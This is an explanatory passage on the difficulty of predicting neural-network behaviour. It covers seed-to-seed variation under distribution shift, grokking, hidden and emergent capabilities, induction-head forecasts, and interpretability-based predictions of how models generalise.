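Chance can also affect behaviour that the usual test doesn't measure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on familiar data but behave differently on other data. The standard deviation in the table shows how far a typical copy was from the average.

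| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 | 0.2 |

If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would be about 11 points apart. Scores on ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do well on pixelated ones, partly because the ordinary scores were so similar. Even on ObjectNet, where average accuracy barely varied, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same classes.

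More data did not remove the problem. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on 300 million images, varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. The networks' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The evidence was weaker for ten networks that diagnose skin conditions, because their accuracy varied more than chance would explain for only one of four skin types.

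A scaling law for ResNet-50 could correctly predict 75.9% accuracy for all 50 copies, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict how its own copy will handle a new camera. The copies presumably rely on different cues, so explaining how each copy works might help. D'Amour and colleagues recommend the simpler step of testing each network directly for the behaviour required of it, which works when someone already knows which conditions to test.

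### Abilities explained after they appeared

Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to get new examples right, which is known as grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in small transformers that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. They worked out that the trained network turns numbers into rotations around a circle. Knowing this let them measure how much of the mechanism was present earlier in training, and they found that it had grown gradually before the sudden improvement.

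Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive such progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of its training. Nanda and colleagues needed a network that could already add before they knew what to measure, so their measure could give a warning in the next training run but not in the first.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied language models saved at many points in training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Across ten training runs at each size, some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all the models with 160 million or 410 million weights did, at unpredictable times. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a version saved just after the ability appeared into the version saved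 just before. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could. This is strong evidence about the cause, but the experiment too required the later model.

An ability can also be present before ordinary tests reveal it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded after about 8,000 training steps and others never did. When they strengthened the internal signals for "small" and "blue", all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked from about the same point. Neither method worked earlier, so the interventions alone did not supply the ability.

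Similarly, after two million training steps on photographs of faces, a generator still did not produce women with hats when asked, but it could when researchers changed its internal signals. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, which is another reason to distrust forecasts that a network will never do something.

### Abilities and failures predicted in advance

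Explanations of grokking have led to at least one successful prediction. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues explained it as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one, in training that favours small weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the weights needed for a general rule don't grow with the number of examples, so training should favour memorising when there are few enough examples. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned the rule would lose it after further training on a smaller set, and that sets of intermediate size would produce only partial success. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

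In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when small transformers would develop induction, the ability to predict "B" after "A" if "B" followed "A" earlier in the text. Earlier research had shown that an attention head that picks out the preceding token forms before induction appears. Howe trained 30 transformers that differed only in their random seed, and forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after a score for this head passed 0.1.

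Howe set this interval using 15 of the 30 original runs, and it was right for the other 15. The same rule, fixed in advance, was also right for all ten wider networks and for nine of ten networks trained on a different artificial language. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 in the original runs, so forecasting from the head narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to 300. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, compared with 975 for the head.

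The rule broke when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, either of which more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule fitted better:

1.11 × alarm step ≤ step at which induction appears ≤ 1.36 × alarm step

This was right for all five networks in another test with the rule fixed in advance, but it is much less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a range of about 6,100 to 7,500, which is not much narrower than the range of the original runs.

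The head also caused false alarms. In an artificial language where it had another use, it formed in all ten runs in which Howe had made induction impossible to learn. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed these false alarms. Knowing one part of a mechanism was not enough, because the same part can serve several abilities.

Other studies predict how a trained network will handle new inputs, rather than what a future network will learn. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked language models questions such as whether a price lies between two limits. They found where a model stores intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. For a new question, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, they copied its intermediate results into the model's processing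 of old questions. If the model then gave the new question's answer, it was probably using its usual method, and its answer to the new question was more likely to be correct. This test raised the average AUC for predicting correct answers on unfamiliar inputs by 13.84% over earlier methods.

However, a signal can predict behaviour without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found attention patterns that predicted how language models would generalise, even when experiments suggested that the patterns suppressed the behaviour. For image classifiers, Chou, Kirsanov and Yang (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, used the geometry of the activations for familiar images to predict poor results on unfamiliar ones. They compare this geometry to a medical biomarker, which can warn of a disease without explaining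 it. If the method can also tell apart networks that differ only in their random seed, it could help with the problem that D'Amour and colleagues found.

None of these studies predicted a new ability in an image network. Howe notes that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that companies train only one copy of their largest models, with no comparison runs in which the ability can't form. Researchers also have to name an ability before they can look for its precursor, and nobody had done that for recognising race from X-rays.
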